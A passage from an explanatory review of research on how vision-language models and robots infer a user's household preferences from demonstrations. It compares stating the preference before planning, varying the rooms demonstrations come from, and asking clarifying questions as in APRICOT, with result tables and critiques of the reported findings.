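A text description leaves out much of a room, but someone has to choose what to include. The model can do this by stating the user's preference in a sentence before it plans. The user can help by demonstrating the preference in more varied settings. If the demonstrations still fit two explanations, the model can ask the user which is right.

### Stating the preference before planning

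Xu and colleagues call their version of the first remedy Inferring the Unspoken (InTU). It uses two prompts. The first contains the demonstrations, the new instruction, a description of the current scene and the list of possible preferences, and the model outputs the preference it infers. The second contains this inferred preference, the instruction, the scene description and the list of possible actions, but no demonstrations, and the model outputs the plan.

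If the second prompt leaves out the demonstrations, the plan should not depend on the room where the user made them. A planner that receives only "put fruit on the bed" can't copy a route past the bookshelf or a movement to the far left of the view.

Xu and colleagues again score each plan by the number of corrections it needs, called the Levenshtein distance. Suppose the correct plan is "pick up apple, wash apple, cut apple, place apple on plate". A plan that leaves out the washing has a distance of 1, because inserting one step repairs it. A plan that cuts the apple before washing it has a distance of 2, because both steps need replacing. All steps count equally, so a plan with a distance of 1 can still leave out the only thing the user cared about.

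The table gives the average number of corrections that Gemini-3.1-Pro's plans needed. The overall figure is the mean of the two levels.

| How Gemini planned | Option level | Sequence level | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the videos | 8.72 | 24.51 | 16.62 |
| After inferring the preference silently | 4.56 | 15.73 | 10.14 |
| After naming the preference | 4.28 | 12.57 | 8.43 |
| From the true preference | 0.16 | 10.24 | 5.20 |

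Naming the preference before planning roughly halved Gemini's error. When Gemini was given the true preference, its option-level plans were almost perfect, so its difficulty at that level was inferring what the user wanted. Its sequence-level plans still needed about ten corrections, so it also had trouble writing long plans.

Gemini achieved 79 per cent of the improvement when Xu and colleagues told it to infer the preference silently and output only the plan. Writing the preference down made almost no further difference at the option level and reduced corrections at the sequence level by about three more. Xu and colleagues describe this extra gain as consistent, but Llama3-8B, the only other model in this comparison, did slightly worse at the option level after naming the preference (9.67) than after inferring it silently (9.24). The table that reports the silent results lists Gemini's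 overall error after naming as 8.19 instead of 8.43, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

Part of the benefit may come simply from telling the model that the user has a preference and listing the possible ones, since the prompt for direct planning does neither.

Gemini's sequence-level results also suggest that something other than the right preference helped improve its plans. Gemini named only 52 per cent of these preferences correctly in new scenes, yet planning from the preferences it named closed 84 per cent of the gap between planning directly and planning from the true preference. If plans based on correct names were about as good as those based on the true preference, plans based on wrong names needed about 15 corrections each, far fewer than the 24.5 for direct planning. A wrong preference may share many steps with the right one, or a short prompt without three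 videos may be easier to plan from.

Some models gained little from naming the preference before planning. EILEV needed 22.99 corrections without this step and 22.96 with it, and it still needed 18.88 when given the true preference. LLaVA-NeXT improved from 25.35 corrections to 21.24 after naming the preference and to 11.10 when given the true one, so it was much better at using a correct preference than at inferring one.

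### Naming did not prevent the drop in new rooms

Xu and colleagues' scene comparison doesn't support their claim that naming a preference forces a model to drop the details of the scene and keep the rule. The comparison scores the preference the model names. Gemini had to name the preference in both conditions, and its sequence-level accuracy still fell by 16 points in new scenes. These errors therefore arose before the model had a named preference to plan from.

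Naming the preference can reduce the room's influence on later steps, but not on the naming itself. Once a model has correctly written "wash fruit before cutting", it can plan without referring to the kitchen where it observed the user. Leaving the demonstrations out of the second prompt keeps details of that kitchen out of the planning step, but it also leaves the planner with no evidence to check the preference against if the model named the wrong one.

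PBP's list of preferences also accounts for part of the effect that Xu and colleagues credit to language, because it gives the model no way to name a feature of the room. Without the list, the sentence itself could describe the room, like Gemini's statement about the sink and the knife.

Researchers could test whether naming the preference makes plans less dependent on the room by measuring planning error in the same scene and in a new scene, with and without naming. If so, a change of room should add fewer corrections when the model names the preference first. Xu and colleagues report planning errors only for PBP's ordinary test, where the scene always changes, so their results lack the same-scene condition needed for this comparison.

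### What a written preference can and cannot do

Robots used written summaries of preferences before PBP existed. In the 2023 paper *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a few typed examples of where a user puts things. In one case, a yellow shirt and white socks went in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt went in the closet. The model summarised this as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then used the summary to choose where new objects should go.

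Across 96 scenarios, this method put 91.2 per cent of new objects in the right place, compared with 78.5 per cent when the model worked directly from the examples. In the clothing case, the model without this method put black socks in the drawer and a white shirt in the closet, as if the user sorted by type of garment. The yellow shirt in the drawer contradicts that rule, so the model had failed to use the one example that distinguished the two explanations.

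A summary doesn't always generalise. Wu and colleagues found that older models tended to list the individual objects from the examples instead of naming a category. One placed 84.1 per cent of the example objects correctly but only 75.7 per cent of new ones. With summaries written by a person, accuracy on new objects reached 97.5 per cent, so users might raise accuracy by several percentage points by correcting a poor summary.

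On a real robot, the summary also made objects easier to recognise. CLIP classified 95.5 per cent of them correctly when it chose among the few categories in the summary, and 70.7 per cent when it chose among the names of all the objects in the scenario. Likewise, a robot that has the rule about fruit only needs to recognise a quince as fruit to put it on the bed. TidyBot as a whole put away 85 per cent of objects correctly, but it received its examples as text, so it did not have to infer from video what a user had done.

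*RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tested TidyBot's method in its own simulated homes. TidyBot's method placed 90.7 per cent of objects acceptably without examples and 85.7 per cent with them. The drop came from bedrooms, where accuracy fell from 89.3 to 71.9 per cent. RoboTidy's own method, which uses a VLM to view the scene, reached 92.7 per cent without examples and 94.6 per cent with them. The high scores without examples suggest that common sense is enough for most placements in this benchmark, so the benchmark reveals little about preferences that differ between people. In TidyBot's original test, common sense alone was right only 45.6 per cent of the time.

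Once a preference has been put into words, a model still has to apply it to what it sees. Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma (2026) tested this step separately in *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models*. Each question gave the model a picture, a stated preference and four possible actions, and the correct answer was the action that a majority of five people chose. GPT-5 mini answered 94.7 per cent of 76 questions correctly, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 80.3 per cent.

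In a second version, the answers referred to objects only by letters marked on the picture, so a model could not answer from the text alone. GPT-5 mini scored 88.9 per cent and LLaVA-NeXT-7B 63.9 per cent, though this version had only 36 questions. GPT-5 mini had also written the questions, which may have helped it. Still, it was right about all 20 unusual preferences here, so it could follow a stated preference that went against common habits. Gao and colleagues did not test whether it could infer those preferences from behaviour.

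A stated preference can also determine which parts of a picture a robot learns from. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, start with two demonstrations in which a user follows the same instruction differently. For example, the user steers a robot straight to the bin when a shirt is on the floor, but around a drill. The system then works in three steps:

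1. GPT-4 reads descriptions of both scenes and proposes preferences that could explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics.
2. Given the most likely preference, it selects the objects that matter for the task.
3. The system blanks out the rest of the picture and trains the robot on what remains.

The filtered picture, like a text log, omits the wallpaper. After training, a real robot avoided a laptop even though it had only seen the user avoid a drill.

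In simulation, this method tended to do better than training on whole pictures or on pictures filtered by the instruction alone, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four of nine tasks. The simulator supplied correct object labels, whereas on the real robot, Peng and colleagues traced most failures to wrong descriptions of what the camera saw. Removing the background therefore protects against one kind of mistake but makes the robot depend on another system's perception.

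### More demonstrations or more rooms

If the demonstrations fit a feature of the room as well as they fit the user's preference, the model needs evidence that distinguishes the preference from the feature, which stating the answer more clearly won't provide.

In PBP, extra demonstrations generally helped models name the preference, though EILEV sometimes did worse with five. Plans improved too, but each added demonstration helped less than the one before, and the video models levelled off. Adding a demonstration usually also added a room, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more rooms.

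The two kinds of addition solve different problems. As the odds calculation showed, another recording from the same flat can't help even an ideal learner decide between the bed and the far left, but it can help a model that missed the action. By the earlier estimate for two-minute videos, LLaVA-NeXT would miss every wash about 10 per cent of the time with three recordings and about 2 per cent with five. More recordings from one kitchen can show that the user washes the fruit, but not whether the user would wash fruit that wasn't lying beside the sink.

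*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested the effect of the number of places separately from that of the number of demonstrations. For each of two tasks, pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad, people recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places. Robots trained in more places did better in eight new ones, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Extra demonstrations in each place soon stopped helping, and using all the demonstrations instead of half made little difference. Four people then spent one afternoon collecting varied demonstrations of two other tasks, and robots trained on these succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with new objects in new places.

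More recent results from simulation are similar. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 demonstrations to train robots to stack cups, and varied the number of simulated scenes the demonstrations covered from 10 to 1,000. Success in 100 new scenes rose steadily with the number of training scenes. When they kept the scenes fixed and added demonstrations, success rose at first and then levelled off.

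The benefit of adding rooms also shrinks as their number grows. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), robots trained in 5 simulated kitchens succeeded 29.6 per cent of the time in ten other kitchens. Success rose to 39.6 per cent with 25 training kitchens and 44.7 per cent with 2,500, so the first 20 extra kitchens helped about twice as much as the next 2,475. Those first 20 added new visual styles but no new layouts, so varying appearance alone seems to have helped.

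### Which differences help

Extra rooms help most when the competing explanations predict different actions there. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) tested this with 400 real demonstrations per model. A robot trained on standard demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 40 trials when objects were in new positions. When the training scenes varied so that the same instruction required different movements, the robot succeeded in 30 of 40. A training method that also used these scenes in pairs raised this to 35, but a difference of five could easily be chance.

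Adding more of the original demonstrations did not have this effect. In simulation, the same researchers trained a model on all of the original LIBERO demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, and its success rate on swapped objects and changed tasks was still at least 34 percentage points lower than on the original ones. This matches the layout tests described earlier.

Varying one feature of the training examples may not help a robot cope with changes in another. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a robot practised with one object in up to 16 scenes. With the better of two training methods, its performance in new scenes improved by 36.5 percentage points. But both methods at first made it worse with new objects than it had been before training, and only the better one recovered as the number of scenes grew. Training with eight scenes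 rather than eight objects made the robot 6.6 points better in new scenes but 9.4 points worse with new objects. A user who puts apples on beds in three homes may therefore teach a robot about apples and beds, but not about fruit in general.

All these robots learned through training, usually from hundreds of demonstrations. Nobody seems to have tested whether a VLM with three demonstrations in its prompt does better in a new room if the demonstrations come from three rooms instead of one. The robot results make an improvement likely, although varied recordings are also harder for a VLM to compare.

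Few users can demonstrate their habits in 32 homes, but a change within one home can work just as well if it breaks the link between the preference and the cue. Carrying fruit to the bed from a shopping bag instead of the counter would rule out "things from this counter" as the explanation. Moving the bed would rule out "the far left" as the destination, though few users would do that. An assistant that keeps watching may also see such exceptions by chance, such as when guests leave the fruit in another room.

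Generating new rooms in a simulator can spare the user this effort, but only if it's clear what the user would do in them. Everyone knows the goal of stacking cups, so the simulator can move the cups and still produce a correct demonstration. But if it moves the bed when the user's preference is unknown, the fruit could follow the bed or stay at the far left, and choosing between them requires knowing the preference that the assistant is trying to learn. The simulator can therefore safely vary only what the user surely doesn't care about, such as the wallpaper in a test about fruit.

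Recordings of other people can't supply the needed variety either; it has to come from the user's own behaviour. *EgoVerse* (2026) divided fixed budgets of two, four and eight hours of recordings among different scenes and people, and found that the relative value of more scenes and more people depended on the task. When the goal is to learn one user's preference, adding people would mix in their preferences.

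### Asking when two explanations remain

An assistant can also ask the user directly, but it is difficult to choose questions that narrow down the possible preferences. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing them. A robot puts groceries into a fridge after watching a user do it twice. A VLM turns the recordings into text, and a language model proposes five preferences that all fit what the user did. At first the system treats the five as equally likely.

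The language model then writes yes-or-no questions about the differences between these candidates. To predict the answers, it plays the part of a user with each preference in turn. APRICOT asks the question with the largest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain}(q)=H(\theta)-\sum_{o\in\{\text{yes, no}\}}P(o\mid q)\,H(\theta\mid q,o)$$

θ is the user's preference, *q* is a question and *o* is the answer. *H* is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the system is about the preference. Five equally likely candidate preferences have an entropy of 2.32 bits. If the user answers reliably, a question that separates two candidates from the other three removes 0.97 bits on average. A question that singles out one candidate removes only 0.72 bits on average, so APRICOT would ask the first question.

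APRICOT also decides whether to ask the user a question. It writes a plan for each candidate preference and stops asking when one plan would put nearly all the groceries in acceptable places, on average across the candidates, weighted by likelihood. In the flat where the bed is at the far left, both explanations lead to the same plan for the fruit, so an assistant with this rule would not ask the user there, but it would ask in a holiday home where the bed is somewhere else.

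Wang and colleagues used 100 simulated tests to compare four ways of finding the preference. We calculated the numbers of questions in the two middle rows from the percentage savings reported in their paper.

| Method | Correct preferences | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Infer from the demonstrations alone | 35% | 0 |
| Let a language model ask and decide | 39% | about 7.7 |
| Propose candidates, then let a language model ask and decide | 43% | about 4 |
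| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

Asking more questions did not produce better answers. Without a method for choosing questions, the language model asked about every possible place for a category until it reached its question limit. In another case, it misunderstood a "no" and picked the wrong candidate. An assistant therefore has to choose its questions well and interpret the answers correctly.

APRICOT still got 42 per cent of the preferences wrong. It assumes that one of its five candidate preferences is right, and if none is, the user's answers cannot add the right one. If an assistant's candidates were all based on features of the room, it might ask whether the fruit goes at the far left or beside the window, and a user who wants it on the bed would have no good answer. The tests also used a language model to simulate users, so real people might answer less consistently.

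In Peng and colleagues' method, GPT-4 gives a probability for each preference it has proposed. If the entropy of these probabilities is too high, meaning the system is unsure, the robot asks the user to describe the preference in their own words. In a 12-person study, participants found this less tiring and less frustrating than choosing the relevant features from a list. The resulting robots also did significantly better on all three tasks, one of which was picking up a favourite food, than robots trained without the preference.

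An open-ended answer from the user can supply a preference that was missing from the model's possible explanations, but the robot asks only when the model is uncertain. The model could become confident in a wrong explanation after many recordings from one flat, if it counts each one as further evidence for the room cue and never evaluates the preference.

### What each remedy costs the user

| Remedy | What the user has to do | When it fails |
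|---|---|---|
| State the preference before planning | Nothing, or read and correct a sentence | The model names the wrong preference and nobody notices |
| Vary the demonstrations | Act in other rooms, or with things in other places | The new settings share the cue, or the model misses the action |
| Ask questions | Answer about two questions per preference | The model is confident in a wrong explanation, or the right one is not among its candidates |

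Having the model state the preference in a sentence is the easiest remedy because it doesn't require the user's involvement. It is more useful if the user reads the sentence, since they can easily correct one like "goes to the sink before using the knife" before the robot acts on it. But reading every sentence takes effort, and the user may miss a mistake in one that sounds sensible.

Each question is quick, but they add up. At APRICOT's average of 2.15 questions per preference, an assistant would need to ask more than 600 to cover all 290 preferences in PBP. It makes sense to ask only when the explanations lead to different actions and a mistake would bother the user.

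The earlier example, in which the rule about fruit began with a probability of 20 per cent, allows a rough comparison between asking the user a question and recording demonstrations. If the assistant asks whether the fruit should go on the bed wherever the bed stands, and the user's answer is right 95 per cent of the time, a "yes" raises the rule's probability to 83 per cent. Two demonstrations recorded in new rooms raise it from 20 to 78 per cent, but they take minutes to make, while the question takes seconds.

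That calculation assumes that the assistant is already considering both explanations. A recording from a new room can also count against a cue that nobody had thought to ask about. For example, if the fruit had always gone to a bed beside a window, a recording of it going to the bed in a room without a window would be evidence that the window didn't determine where it went.
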